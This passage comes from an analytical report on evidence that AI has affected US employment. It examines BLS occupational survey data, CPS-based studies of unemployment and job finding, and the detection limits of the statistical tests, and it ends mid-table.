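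An exposure rating can help predict unemployment even if higher exposure went with lower unemployment, because the method, LASSO regression, can give each rating a positive or negative weight. Without the other information, computer use, the OECD economists' rating and Webb's robot score raised predicted unemployment risk, while the Felten index and the LLM rating lowered it. With education, skills and the other information included, Webb's robot score had the largest positive weight, his AI score had a very small weight, the Felten index had a weight of zero, and the LLM rating's weight was still slightly negative. The ratings overlap, so no single weight is reliable, but the pattern suggests that unemployment risk was tied more to robots and older computing than to AI.

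The ratings may also largely be capturing fixed differences between occupations. Frank and colleagues applied a single version of each rating to the whole decade, including the much later LLM rating. A fixed score can help explain why construction workers claim benefits more often than managers, but not why claims rise in a particular year. Because there are only about 22 major groups, a dozen scores can account for much of the difference between the groups' averages. The baseline controls for permanent differences between states, but the only permanent differences between occupations it controls for are those in education and skills.

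Unemployment risk depends on how long people stay on benefits as well as on how many lose their jobs. The study establishes that flat employment in an exposed occupation does not rule out a rise in job loss, but it is much less convincing as a measure of how much job loss AI caused.

### Was there a break in the mid-2010s?

If machine learning had begun to remove jobs on a large scale in the mid-2010s, the mix of occupations should have started to change faster. Handel checked this in *Occupational Projections, Automation, and the Future of Work*, using OEWS data for 1999 to 2018. One measure was the index of dissimilarity, the share of workers who would have to change occupation for the mix in one year to match the mix in another. It rose smoothly, with no consistent acceleration. The clerical share of jobs fell by about 1.8 percentage points a decade, but that decline began after 2003,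 long before the advances in machine learning. OEWS changed its coverage between 2003 and 2004, so the starting date is uncertain.

Employment in individual occupations can depart from the smooth trend in the total. In the OEWS series reported in the Bureau of Labor Statistics study, employment of programmers fell by about 3.6% a year from 1999 to 2009 and 5.1% a year from 2009 to 2018. Employment of telemarketers fell by 4.5% a year in the first period and 6.7% a year in the second. Both occupations shrank faster in the second period, but these figures don't show whether the change began in the mid-2010s or whether it was related to AI. By the time of the study, software could write code from plain-language requests, but the code often failed or needed a person to correct it.

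US output per hour also grew too slowly to suggest a sudden wave of automation. Marlar puts productivity growth at 1.3% a year from 2007 to 2017, compared with 2.8% from 1947 to 1973. Some economists reply that firms need years to reorganise before a new technology raises measured productivity. That delay would also help explain why AI had so little visible effect on employment.

Vacancies at exposed workplaces after 2014 show the only sign of a break, and it depends on which exposure rating is used. Occupational employment shows no break, but OEWS data lag, so a sudden change just after May 2017 would not have appeared in full until May 2020, when the pandemic had already closed much of the economy.

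## The annual occupational survey through May 2025

In the year to May 2025, employment fell by 0.2% in 18 occupations that BLS had flagged as exposed to AI, while total employment rose by 0.8%. The figure comes from a Bloomberg story, which the Daily Herald reprinted as *US is starting to see heavy job losses*. The 18 occupations have about 10 million jobs, so they lost roughly 20,000. If they had grown as fast as the rest of the economy, they would have had about 110,000 more jobs.

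### How BLS chose the 18 occupations

The list comes from a November 2024 BLS article on the agency's employment projections for 2023–33. It includes customer service representatives, medical secretaries, general secretaries (not medical, legal or executive), sales representatives for wholesalers and manufacturers, sales engineers, credit clerks, and broadcast announcers and disc jockeys. The technology site Ubergizmo also names paralegals, technical writers and graphic designers. BLS described the 18 occupations as examples where it was reasonable to expect AI to have an effect, and warned against treating the list as complete.

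BLS explained its approach in *Incorporating AI impacts in BLS employment projections* (2025). The effects of established technologies already appear in past employment data, but for a new technology, BLS generally adjusts a projection only when research gives a clear idea of the effect on jobs. In the early 2000s, it adjusted its projection for photographic process workers because digital cameras were plainly replacing film. It projected a fall of 23.6% from 2004 to 2014, and employment fell by 67%, from 86,300 to 28,800. In the 2010s, it did not adjust for driverless trucks, and the number of heavy truck drivers grew from about 1.7 million in 2012 to over 2.2 million in 2023.

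In its projections for 2024–34, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) named 24 occupations that AI was likely to affect. Together they had 11.9 million jobs in 2024, and BLS's projections for the individual occupations add up to a fall of only 0.8% by 2034. None of the 24 is in computing. Many software developers use AI, but BLS expected demand for software to outweigh any saving in labour, and projected that their employment would grow by 17.9% over 2023–33. The list is therefore a forecast rather than an exposure rating, and BLS drew it up separately from the four exposure categories it published in 2026. BLS assumes that technology will change employment at its historical pace, and says that its methods are not designed for rapid change.

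BLS would have known which occupations had been shrinking when it chose the 18, and software had been replacing office staff for decades. A fall in employment among the 18 may therefore partly continue an old trend. But BLS could not have chosen them because of later falls, since it finalised the 2023–33 projections in mid-2024, with 2023 as the base year.

### Two occupations that decide the result

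Bloomberg also reported the result excluding medical secretaries, whose employment was growing quickly along with health care. The other 17 occupations lost 1.6% of their jobs, their second annual fall in a row.

The two percentages imply that medical secretaries gained about 127,000 jobs, or 15%, over the year. If the 18 occupations had 10 million jobs in May 2025, a fall of 0.2% is a net loss of about 20,000. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 961,610 medical secretaries that month, which leaves 9.04 million jobs in the other 17 occupations. After a fall of 1.6%, those 17 had lost about 147,000 jobs from 9.19 million a year earlier. The gain among medical secretaries is the difference between the two losses. Because the published figures are rounded, it could be anywhere from about 110,000 to 145,000.

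The Employment Projections series supports a gain of this size. Its 2024 figure for medical secretaries is 850,000, including any who were self-employed, which is 112,000 below the May 2025 OEWS count. BLS had projected a gain of only 35,300 from 2024 to 2034.

A real increase of 15% in one year is hard to believe. OEWS normally smooths out sudden changes, because four of the six survey panels carry over from one year to the next. If health care employers had expanded by 4% without changing their mix of staff, they would have added about 33,000 medical secretaries. To produce the rest of the gain, medical secretaries' share of staff would have to be between a fifth and a third higher in the two newest panels than in the older ones, depending on the weight of the new panels. The estimate more likely combines several years of growth with changes in how employers describe these jobs or how OEWS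 staff code them. An "administrative assistant" in a clinic could plausibly be coded as either a medical or a general secretary.

Such coding matters for the 1.6% fall in the 17 occupations. General secretaries lost 31,030 jobs, or 1.8%. If all of those jobs had just been recoded as medical secretaries, the real fall would be about 1.3%. The 0.2% fall for all 18 occupations would not change, because that group includes both kinds of secretary.

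Customer service representatives, like medical secretaries, have a large effect on the total. They lost 130,180 jobs, or 4.8%, and leaving them out instead of medical secretaries reverses the result. The last two rows of this table are approximations calculated from the published figures.

| Occupations included | Employment change, May 2024 to May 2025 |
|---|---|
| All 18 | −0.2% |
| Without medical secretaries | −1.6% |
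| Without customer service representatives | +1.5% |
| Without either | −0.3% |

Medical secretaries could be left out because an ageing population needs more health care regardless of AI. But BLS listed them because AI can speed up billing and insurance claims, and dropping an exposed occupation because it grew biases the result towards a fall. Without either of the two occupations, employment in the remaining 16 hardly fell, though its growth rate was still about 1 percentage point below that of total employment.

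The steepest percentage falls were in small occupations. From May 2022 to May 2025, employment fell by 26.2% among credit authorizers, checkers and clerks, by 20.8% among broadcast announcers and disc jockeys, and by 13.2% among sales engineers. The May 2022 and May 2025 estimates share no survey panels, so comparing them is safer than comparing consecutive years. Only 12,030 credit clerks and 51,790 sales engineers remained in May 2025, and the two occupations together had lost about 12,000 jobs in three years. Customer service lost more than ten times that number in one year.

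### Customer service representatives

Customer service is the strongest case on the list for an effect of AI. Representatives mostly answer questions by phone or in writing, their employment grew rapidly until the late 2010s, and the recent fall is far too large to be sampling error. In OEWS, the number of representatives fell from 2,725,930 in May 2024 to 2,595,750 in May 2025.

The decline began earlier, however. *Rethinking Automation Risk* (Broady, Dunson and Barr, 2026), a Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago working paper, reports a 7% fall from 2019 to 2024. That is about 1.4% a year, so the latest fall of 4.8% looks like a sharp acceleration. But OEWS pools its panels, so some of the jobs it shows disappearing in the latest year may have gone a year or two earlier.

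The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) had projected that the number of customer service representatives would fall by 153,700 between 2024 and 2034, from 2,814,000 to 2,660,300. Its *Customer Service Representatives* page later put the 2025 figure at 2,666,000, so almost all of the decline projected for the decade had happened in one year. These figures, which include the self-employed, take their occupational detail from OEWS, so they do not independently confirm the OEWS results. BLS now projects a further 5% fall by 2035.

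BLS attributes the expected decline to automation, especially in retail, which employs 15% of these workers. It mentions self-service systems, social media and mobile apps, as well as more advanced technology to come. This explanation also covers much older software that doesn't need a language model, such as apps that let customers track parcels.

Offshoring is another possible cause, and OEWS cannot separate it from AI. If a bank moves its call centre from Ohio to Manila, the US count falls by the same amount as if a chatbot had taken over the calls. But firms were already sending calls abroad in 2008–18, when the occupation gained 720,000 jobs. Offshoring can explain the recent fall only if it sped up or if growth in the demand for customer service slowed. AI could also encourage offshoring, for example by helping foreign staff write replies in fluent English. Company announcements often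 do not make the cause clear. Broady and colleagues cite the clothing retailer H&M, which announced 181 layoffs at a Chicago call centre in February 2026 without mentioning AI.

The fall could have happened without many layoffs. BLS expects about 289,500 openings a year as representatives change occupation or leave the labour force. If people left at a similar rate in the year to May 2025, employers could have cut 130,180 jobs by leaving 45% of the vacated posts unfilled. In that case, the cuts would mostly have affected people looking for these jobs.

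### How other BLS forecasts turned out

BLS also published case studies of occupations that AI might affect. For seven of them, the agency's ten-year projections can be compared with the first year of change, from its *National employment and wage data from the Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics* for May 2024 to the May 2025 estimates.

| Occupation | Projected change, 2023–33 | Change, May 2024 to May 2025 |
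|---|---|---|
| Software developers | +17.9% | +2.0% |
| Personal financial advisers | +17.1% | −1.4% |
| Database architects | +10.8% | +3.7% |
| Database administrators | +8.2% | −4.4% |
| Budget analysts | +3.9% | 0.0% |
| Claims adjusters, examiners and investigators | −4.4% | +6.3% |
| Car damage appraisers for insurers | −9.2% | +48.4% |

BLS expected insurers to need fewer claims adjusters and car damage appraisers because AI can estimate repair costs from photographs, but these two occupations grew the most. One year of data provides little information about a ten-year projection, and the increase in appraisers, from 7,790 to 11,560, is probably mostly survey error, because the occupation is very small. Unexpected rises like these are weak evidence that AI creates jobs, so falls of similar size in other small occupations are equally weak evidence that it destroys them.

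Employment figures for programming occupations depend heavily on job titles. Between May 2024 and May 2025, employment fell by 16.1% among computer programmers, 11.0% among web developers and 6.5% among software testers. But employment among software developers rose by 33,450, and the broad group that contains all these occupations shrank by only 0.2%, from 2,154,370 to 2,150,380. When an employer retitles a programmer as a developer, the job moves from one occupation to the other in the data.

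The number of programming jobs was also falling long before ChatGPT. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *May 2015 National Occupational Employment and Wage Estimates* counted 289,420 programmers. By May 2024 there were 109,870, an average fall of about 10% a year, although the codes for software occupations changed in between. The latest fall is steeper than that average, but it is a poor guide to demand for people who write code. Employment in the broad group is a better guide, and it grew about 1 percentage point more slowly than total employment.

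### The Chicago Fed comparison, 2019–2024

Broady and colleagues took the 40 occupations with the highest Microsoft usage scores and the 40 with the lowest, and matched most of them to OEWS employment from 2019 to 2024. Employment rose by 335,800, or 4.1%, in the high-scoring occupations, which include writers, sales representatives and customer service staff. It fell by 1.3% in the low-scoring ones, which mostly involve physical work or running machines.

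Broady and colleagues suggest that AI may have made workers in the high-scoring occupations more productive without replacing them. But the yearly figures in their paper show that the gap had opposite signs before and after 2022.

| Occupations | 2019–22 | 2022–24 | 2019–24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38 with the highest usage scores | about +2% | about +2% | +4.1% |
| 35 with the lowest usage scores | −6.6% | +5.7% | −1.3% |
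| Gap | about +9 points | about −4 points | +5.4 points |

The pandemic accounts for much of the early gap, because people in physical jobs could rarely work from home. Since 2022 the high-scoring occupations have fallen behind, which is consistent with an effect of AI but also with a late recovery in manual work. In 2024 the low-scoring occupations still had fewer jobs than in 2019. Neither group kept up with total OEWS employment, which grew by about 5% from 2019 to 2024, so choosing only the two extremes leaves out the occupations that grew fastest.

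The same paper sorts 70 of these occupations by Frey and Osborne's probability of computerisation. On average, employment fell by 3% in the 36 high-risk occupations (a probability of 0.7 or more) and by 6% in the 18 moderate-risk ones (0.3 to 0.7). It rose by 8% in the 16 low-risk ones. These averages give each occupation equal weight, so the high-risk average was pulled up by 131% growth in fashion and artists' models, which had only 3,780 jobs in May 2025. Without this occupation, average employment in the high-risk group would have fallen by about 6%, the same as in the moderate-risk group.

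High exposure went with job growth under one rating and decline under the other, even though both comparisons used the same survey and largely the same occupations. One reason is that only the Microsoft comparison adds up jobs, which gives larger occupations more weight. The ratings also differ on manual work such as roofing and dishwashing, which only Frey and Osborne's puts at high risk.

### Jobs exposed to robots

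Neither rating measures exposure to robots by itself. The closest proxy in the Chicago Fed paper is the group of occupations with a high Frey and Osborne probability and a low Microsoft score, since a machine might do the work but a chatbot could not. The next table averages the paper's figures for each combination of ratings, giving every occupation equal weight.

| Frey and Osborne risk | High Microsoft score | Low Microsoft score |
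|---|---|---|
| High | −11% (14 occupations, without models) | −3% (21 occupations) |
| Moderate | −1% (9) | −11% (9) |
| Low | +2% (12) | +27% (4) |

The 21 occupations that come closest to forming a robot-exposed group lost an average of 3% of their jobs between 2019 and 2024. Occupations classed as exposed on both ratings did worse, in large part because telemarketers and switchboard operators each lost about half their jobs. Telemarketing had been shrinking since at least 1999. The groups are small. The low-risk manual group has only four occupations, including prosthodontists (dentists who fit crowns and dentures), whose numbers rose by 55%.

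Employment changes in individual manual jobs vary so much that the average is not very informative. Employment fell by 26% among workers who feed and unload machines, by 28% among foundry mould makers and by 45% among production workers' helpers. It rose by 5% among roofers and cement masons and by 28% among operators of forklifts and other industrial trucks, an occupation that Frey and Osborne gave a 93% probability of computerisation. Factory automation may have caused some of the job losses, but the paper has no data on where employers installed robots.

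Colombo and colleagues found that employment grew faster in more exposed occupations, using an exposure rating that includes robots. They measured growth over successive four-year windows, ending with 2019–23, and compared closely related occupations within the same industry, which removes many of the differences between workplaces such as offices and factories. However, each task's score combines the abilities of language models, image processing and robots, so the result cannot isolate the effect of robots. The last window also ended only about six months after ChatGPT's release.

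### White-collar occupations since 2012

Office and manual workers differ in many ways besides AI exposure, including how the pandemic affected them, which makes comparisons between them hard to interpret. *Execution and Evaluation* (Gan, 2026) avoids some of this problem by comparing white-collar occupations with one another. The study linked OEWS estimates from May 2012 to May 2025 for 323 occupations or small groups of occupations whose codes could be matched throughout. It tested whether employment grew more slowly in those with higher scores on the LLM rating by Eloundou and colleagues, after allowing for routine work and another feature of their tasks.

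| Period | Difference in annual growth for an LLM score 0.1 higher | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 2012–16 | −0.45 points | 0.15 |
| 2016–19 | −0.56 points | 0.20 |
| 2019–22 | −0.35 points | 0.18 |
| 2022–25 | −0.89 points | 0.17 |

The last three rows use BLS's current estimation method throughout, and the first uses the older one. In 2022–25, a white-collar occupation with a score of 0.7 grew about 3.6 percentage points a year more slowly than one with a score of 0.3. But in 2016–19, before ChatGPT was released, the gap was already about 2.2 points a year.

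The gap after 2022 was clearly wider than in 2019–22 (p = 0.009, so chance alone would rarely produce so large a difference), but not distinguishable from the gap in 2016–19. Data starting in 2019 would therefore show a break around the time of ChatGPT's release, while data starting in 2016 would show an older decline that may have become steeper.

The comparison group matters just as much. Gan also compared employment growth from May 2019 to May 2025 with a newer exposure score, for which a language model judged which tasks a 2026 system could do to a professional standard. Among white-collar occupations, a score 0.1 higher was associated with about 5% less growth. Across all 708 occupations with data, including manual ones, there was no relationship. This helps reconcile the study with the Chicago Fed paper, in which exposed office jobs did better than manual jobs over a similar period.

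The white-collar result mostly reflects differences between broad families of occupations, such as office support, management and health care. When Gan compared occupations only within the same family, the link between the newer score and growth was no longer statistically significant. Office support scores high and has been shrinking, while demand for health workers has been rising, and both trends began without AI.

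One result still holds when occupations are compared within families. Gan divided tasks into execution, such as writing a report or code, and evaluation, such as checking whether the report or code is right. The study then split 364 white-collar occupations at the median twice, once by how much of their work is execution and once by how much people use Claude for their tasks.

| Average employment change, 2022–25 | Low Claude use | High Claude use |
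|---|---|---|
| Less execution | +6.9% | +3.7% |
| More execution | +3.4% | −4.6% |

Only the occupations high on both measures lost jobs on average. Their employment still fell about 5% behind that of occupations low on both when Gan allowed for differences between occupational families. We would expect this pattern if AI replaces people who produce first drafts more readily than people who check them. It could also arise without AI, because occupations with more execution work have grown more slowly in every period since 2012. The usage data start in December 2024, near the end of the period, so changes in employment may have affected AI use as well as the reverse.

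Gan looked for firmer evidence by comparing the same occupation across industries. If AI were causing the decline, execution-heavy occupations should have shrunk fastest in sectors that adopted AI early. Gan found this pattern in 2022–25, measuring early adoption by the share of firms in each sector that already used AI in 2017. The estimate for 2016–19 was about as large, though too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The 2022–25 pattern disappeared once Gan accounted for specialised software use, and a finer comparison between industries showed no such pattern. The recent decline in exposed white-collar work is real, but OEWS offers little evidence that AI adoption caused it.

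### Apollo's panel and the effect on pay

*The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026) found an effect on pay but none on employment. Edlich and Slok, who work for the investment firm Apollo Global Management, followed 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025. They classed an occupation as highly exposed if it scored at least 0.5 on Anthropic's usage measure. They used a difference-in-differences regression to compare how pay and employment changed in these occupations and in all the others after ChatGPT's release.

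Edlich and Slok report that real wage growth in highly exposed occupations declined by 6.7%. They estimate the loss at $28 billion a year across 5.8 million workers, or about $4,800 each. Since $4,800 is close to 6.7% of the average US wage of $69,770, the 6.7% figure seems to mean that pay ended up that much lower than it would otherwise have been. The decline was 10.7% in the lowest-paid quarter of occupations and 24.3% among service workers, with no significant effect among top earners. Edlich and Slok conclude that firms are keeping the gains from AI by holding down pay instead of cutting staff.

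Pay in exposed occupations can also fall behind because other workers get larger raises. In the Chicago Fed paper, average pay in 2023 rose 13.4% in the occupations with the lowest Microsoft scores and 4.5% in those with the highest. Employers were short of manual workers after the pandemic, and that shortage could have produced Apollo's result without any effect of AI. When Gan compared white-collar occupations only with one another, the newer AI score had no clear relationship with wage growth from 2019 to 2025.

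Apollo's employment result seems to contradict Gan's, since both used OEWS-style occupational data and Anthropic's measure of Claude use. Gan found that white-collar occupations one standard deviation higher on that measure had employment growth about 2.6% lower in 2022–25. Much of the disagreement probably comes from three choices:

- **The cut-off.** Occupations that score below 0.5 count as unexposed in Apollo's study, even if people use Claude for a good deal of their work. The exposed group has less than 4% of US jobs, which makes a moderate effect hard to detect.
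- **The comparison group.** Apollo compares exposed occupations with manual ones as well as with other office jobs. Gan's own results show that a negative link among white-collar occupations can vanish when manual jobs are included.
- **The baseline.** Apollo measures the change from an average of earlier years that include both the pandemic and the hiring boom, while Gan starts in May 2022.

Failing to detect an effect on employment therefore does not show that there was none. Gan's negative result is consistent with a finding of no effect from AI, because the most exposed white-collar occupations were already growing more slowly before 2022.

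## Monthly household data since late 2022

The CPS shows no clear fall in total employment in AI-exposed occupations relative to others since ChatGPT's release, but its sample is so small that it could miss a relative loss of 2.5 million jobs. By 2026, several studies had found that unemployed people from exposed occupations were taking longer to find work.

### The first studies, in 2025

The economist Bharat Chandar looked for an effect of AI in the CPS in 2025 and found little sign of one across the whole workforce. His review that October, *AI and Labor Markets* (Chandar 2025), identified four CPS studies, including his own, and concluded that they showed at most small changes in hiring in exposed jobs.

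Sarah Eckhardt and Nathan Goldschlag of the Economic Innovation Group, a think tank, found that unemployment had risen less among workers in more exposed occupations, according to Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market*. We would expect the opposite if AI were causing widespread layoffs.

The Budget Lab at Yale, a research centre, took a broader approach and measured how fast the mix of occupations was changing. Datamation describes its measure as a dissimilarity index, the kind of index Handel used for the years before 2018. The standard formula is

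D = ½ × sum over occupations of |share now − share at the start|.

Suppose three occupations have 20%, 30% and 50% of all workers, and later 18%, 31% and 51%. Ignoring signs, the changes in their shares add up to 4 points, and D is half of that, or 2 points. This means 2% of workers would have to change occupation to restore the original mix.

In Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse*, Budget Lab researchers compared the 33 months after ChatGPT's release with similar periods after the arrival of computers and the internet. The mix of occupations changed slightly faster after ChatGPT's release, but the faster change had begun before it. The shares of workers in jobs with high, medium and low AI exposure stayed steady, and unemployed people were not increasingly likely to come from exposed jobs.

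The index would show an upheaval but could easily miss a moderate loss of exposed jobs. If a fifth of workers are in highly exposed occupations and employment there falls by 5% while other employment stays the same, the exposed share drops from 20% to 19.2%, and D rises by just 0.8 points. The index also doesn't identify which occupations are shrinking because of AI, since rapid hiring of care workers raises it too.

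Some early findings were less reassuring. In August 2025 the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis suggested that AI might be starting to displace US jobs, according to CFO Brew's *Industries with most AI prevalence could be showing early signs* (2025). In July 2025, Dominski and Lee's *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* compared the six months to March 2023 with the six months to March 2025. It found that occupations with larger increases in AI exposure had lower employment, higher unemployment and shorter working hours. Chandar's review counts this paper among the four that show at most small changes, so the disagreement is partly about what counts as small.

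### Why employment and unemployment can move differently

The CPS assigns unemployed people to the occupation of their last job. People looking for their first job have no last occupation, so unemployment in exposed occupations does not rise if employers stop hiring them for those occupations. It also does not rise when someone loses a job and stops looking for another.

Take an invented occupation with 1,000,000 people in work and 30,000 unemployed, an unemployment rate of 2.9%.

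| What happens | People in work | Unemployment rate |
|---|---|---|
| Employers lay off 20,000 people, who all look for work | 980,000 | 4.9% |
| Employers do not replace 20,000 people who retire | 980,000 | 3.0% |
| Employers fill vacancies from other occupations, and the unemployed search for a third longer | 1,000,000 | 3.8% |

Employment falls by the same amount in the first two cases, but the unemployment rates are very different. In the third, unemployment rises although employment does not change. A study that measures only one of these outcomes can therefore miss an effect that another study finds.

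Unemployment can rise because more people lose or leave their jobs or because the unemployed take longer to find new ones. If a share s of workers becomes unemployed each month and a share f of the unemployed finds work, and these rates stay constant, the unemployment rate settles at

u = s / (s + f).

With s at 1% and f at 30%, unemployment is 3.2%. If f falls to 25%, unemployment rises to 3.8% without any extra layoffs. For job losses alone to have the same effect, s would have to rise to 1.2%.

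### Unemployment in exposed occupations

Massenkoff and McCrory's *Labor market impacts*, published by Anthropic in March 2026, compared unemployment among the most exposed quarter of workers with unemployment among the 30% whose occupations scored zero on their exposure rating, which is based on Claude use. Since ChatGPT's release, unemployment had risen slightly more in the exposed group, but the difference was too small to distinguish from zero.

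The two groups differ greatly. Just before ChatGPT was released, the exposed workers earned 47% more on average, and 17.4% of them had graduate degrees, compared with 4.5% of the unexposed. During the pandemic, unemployment rose much more among the unexposed, who more often had to work in person. A recession or recovery can therefore change the unemployment gap between the groups regardless of any effect from AI.

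Anthropic estimates that this test could detect an extra rise in unemployment of about 1 percentage point. It would easily detect a white-collar equivalent of the 2007–09 recession, which doubled the unemployment rate, because a doubling would take the exposed group from 3% to 6%. But if the most exposed quarter has about 40 million workers, nearly 400,000 more could be out of work without the test detecting it.

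*Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* (Kaymak, 2026), published by the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland in November, reports that unemployment has risen more since late 2022 in occupations whose tasks are more exposed to AI's capabilities, especially among young workers. Workers in exposed occupations were taking longer to find new jobs, but they were not losing or leaving their jobs at a faster rate.

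This fits a labour market in which employers avoid both hiring and firing. If AI lets a firm manage with fewer analysts, the firm can keep its current ones and advertise fewer posts, leaving fewer jobs for analysts who are already out of work. The same would happen if the firm had hired too many analysts in 2021, so Kaymak's result shows how unemployment rose in exposed occupations without establishing why employers needed fewer people.

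Borovičková and Macaluso (2026), economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, found much the same pattern with a different rating. In *Worker Types, AI Exposure and the Recent Decline in Job-Finding Rates*, they sorted workers into four groups by Webb's patent-based score. The rates at which people left unemployment had historically moved closely together across the groups. Since 2023 they have diverged, and job finding has fallen most in the highly exposed occupations.

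They also sorted workers by how steadily they had been employed. Between November 2022 and September 2025, the monthly job-finding rate fell by 13 percentage points among people who are almost always in work, and by only 2 points among those who are strongly attached to the labour market but unemployed more often. In the 2007–09 recession, the rates fell by 19 and 10 points respectively. The recent difficulty finding work is therefore unusually concentrated among people who used to find jobs easily.

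In a companion article, *Aggregate or Structural*, Borovičková and Macaluso (2026) calculate that less-exposed workers account for roughly half of the national fall in job finding since mid-2023. They call AI exposure an important but not dominant factor. Construction workers and waiters also take longer to find jobs than they used to, so something besides direct exposure to AI must be slowing hiring.

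### Programmers

People use AI most often for computing and mathematical work, which made up more than a third of queries to Claude in early 2025. In *AI and Coder Employment*, Crane and Soto (2026) looked for an effect of AI in occupations for which O*NET rates programming as an important skill. These "coders" make up about 3.7% of US workers and are mostly software developers, web developers, computer scientists and programmers, with some mathematicians and physicists.

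Crane and Soto estimated how fast coder employment was growing before November 2022 and whether its growth changed afterwards. They first had to adjust the CPS figures, because total employment grew by 0.3% in the CPS between March 2023 and March 2024 but by 1.2% in the payroll survey. That difference would make employment growth seem to slow in many occupations. To correct for it, they multiplied coders' share of CPS employment by total employment in the payroll survey.

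They also allowed for slow growth in the industries that employ coders. They multiplied each industry's share of all coders by the growth in that industry's other employment. Adding these up gives the rate at which coder employment would have grown if every industry had kept the same proportion of coders. If 40% of coders work in an industry that grows by 5% and 60% in industries that grow by 1%, expected growth is 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 1, or 2.6%. If coder employment actually grows by 0.6%, the 2-point shortfall reflects employers using fewer coders relative to other workers.

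| Industries | Coders' annual growth before ChatGPT | Change in annual growth afterwards | Same, allowing for industry growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 4.9% | −3.9 points (0.4) | −3.2 points (0.6) |
| At least 10% coders | 6.1% | −6.2 points (0.7) | −3.6 points (1.1) |
| Fewer than 10% coders | 3.9% | −2.0 points (0.5) | −3.0 points (0.4) |

Coder employment has continued to grow since ChatGPT's release, but by only about 1% a year. Weak growth in the technology industry explains some of the slowdown, but about 3 percentage points a year remain unexplained.

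As a check, Crane and Soto repeated the test on the fifth of workers whose occupations use Claude least. Growth in that group showed no significant change in the full sample, but it slowed by about 1 point a year when they excluded 2022 and 2023, which somewhat weakens the check.

A shortfall of 3% a year for three years would reduce 5.8 million coder jobs to about 5.3 million, 500,000 fewer than there would otherwise have been. Crane and Soto do not claim that AI eliminated 500,000 jobs. Many of the missing coders probably found work in other occupations, and the calculation leaves out any jobs that AI creates elsewhere.

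The timing also makes ChatGPT a doubtful explanation. A statistical test for sudden changes dates the break to June 2022, five months before the chatbot's release, and the gap did not widen substantially until mid-2024. Measured against its 2016–19 trend, coder employment showed very little shortfall even in late 2025. The slowdown might reflect the end of a pandemic hiring boom, although coder employment also fell relative to that of other staff in the same industries.

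The result depends somewhat on who counts as a coder. When the researchers made the group about a quarter larger or smaller, nearly all the estimates stayed negative, but about half were no longer statistically significant. They found no break in coders' average pay. The study is good evidence that demand for coders slowed relative to demand for their colleagues, but weaker evidence that language models caused the slowdown.

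### A rating that changes as AI improves

Instead of rating occupations once, Dominski and Lee's 2026 version rates them at four stages: machine learning before ChatGPT, chatbots, reasoning models that work through problems in steps, and agents that carry out tasks by themselves. Three language models divide each O*NET task into smaller parts and judge how much time AI would save (A), how much of the work it could complete (B) and how much better a person would do it (C). The score, from 0 to 100, is

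E = [A + B + (100 − C)] / 3.

For example, if A is 60, B is 50 and C is 40, the score is (60 + 50 + 60) / 3, or about 57.

The average occupation's score rises from about 12 before ChatGPT to 27 with chatbots, 36 with reasoning models and 45 with agents. From the first stage to the last, computer programmers gain 65 points and dishwashers gain 9. Dominski and Lee compare occupations by this increase rather than by the final score. The increase has a correlation of 0.71 with the share of workers who say they use generative AI at work, compared with 0.57 for the final score. The original 2023 LLM rating has a correlation of 0.73, so the more elaborate method is not noticeably better at identifying who uses AI.

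The study compares the first half of 2026 with the first half of 2023 in 451 occupations, adjusting for workers' age, sex, race, education and region. Each estimate below is the difference associated with an increase in exposure that is one standard deviation larger, or about 12 points. That is roughly the gap between the average office support occupation and the average computing one.

| Outcome | Estimate | Standard error |
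|---|---|---|
| Employment | −1.89 log points | 1.45 |
| Unemployment rate | +0.16 points | 0.12 |
| Share working part-time | −0.74 points | 0.25 |
| Weekly hours | +0.20 | 0.09 |
| Real hourly earnings | +1.94 log points | 0.80 |

A log point is close to 1% for small changes. Neither the fall in employment nor the rise in unemployment is distinguishable from zero. The same test on changes between 2018–19 and 2021–22 also shows no significant difference, so this study does not show the pre-trend that Gan found among white-collar occupations in OEWS.

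Employment did fall among workers without a bachelor's degree, by 5.3 log points for each standard deviation of exposure, largely because there were fewer young workers in this group. The number of graduates rose by 2.8 log points, but that estimate could be due to chance, and a similar rise had appeared before ChatGPT's release. The people left in exposed occupations were older and better educated on average, which helps explain the longer hours and higher pay. When Dominski and Lee compared workers with similar characteristics, they found no change in pay.

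Unemployment among graduates rose by 0.55 percentage points for each standard deviation of occupational exposure, with a standard error of 0.20. Dominski and Lee infer that more graduates were losing or leaving jobs in exposed occupations. But the unemployment rate would also rise if the same number lost their jobs and then searched for longer. Kaymak found this pattern among exposed workers generally.

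### How large a fall the CPS could miss

The standard error of 1.45 can be used to calculate how many jobs the most exposed occupations could lose before a study like this would detect the loss.

1. To be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, an estimate must be at least 1.96 times its standard error. Here that is 1.96 × 1.45, or 2.84 log points for each standard deviation of exposure.
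2. Dominski and Lee put the most and least exposed quarters of occupations about 2.6 standard deviations apart. Fifths are more extreme groups than quarters, so they would be about 2.9 apart if the scores roughly follow a bell curve.
3. The smallest significant gap between the top and bottom fifths is therefore 2.9 × 2.84, or 8.2 log points. That is a relative fall of about 8%.

If the most exposed fifth has 32 million workers, 8% of that group is about 2.5 million jobs. The one-year fall of 130,180 customer service jobs in OEWS equals only 0.4% of the group.

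Even a true fall of 8%, or 1.96 standard errors, would be statistically significant only half the time, because sampling error is as likely to make the estimate too small as too large. To have an 80% chance of being detected, the fall would have to be about 2.8 standard errors, which is 11%, or 3.5 million jobs.

The estimate implies that employment in the most exposed fifth fell about 5% relative to the least exposed fifth over three years. The 95% confidence interval runs from a relative fall of nearly 13% to a relative gain of nearly 3%. The effect is not statistically significant, and the interval rules out a collapse in exposed employment, but it does not rule out a loss that would matter a great deal to the people affected.

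The calculation applies to this study's rating, controls and period, and assumes that the effect grows steadily with exposure. A study of one occupation with an unusually large loss could detect that loss sooner. The survey is also less precise because it has no data for October 2025, when the government shutdown prevented CPS interviews. BLS did not collect the answers later.

### Why later findings differ from earlier ones

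| Study | Rating or group | Employment | Unemployment or job finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget Lab, 2025 | Tasks that ChatGPT could speed up | Exposed share steady | No rising exposure among the unemployed |
| Eckhardt and Goldschlag, 2025 | AI exposure | | Unemployment rose less in exposed jobs |
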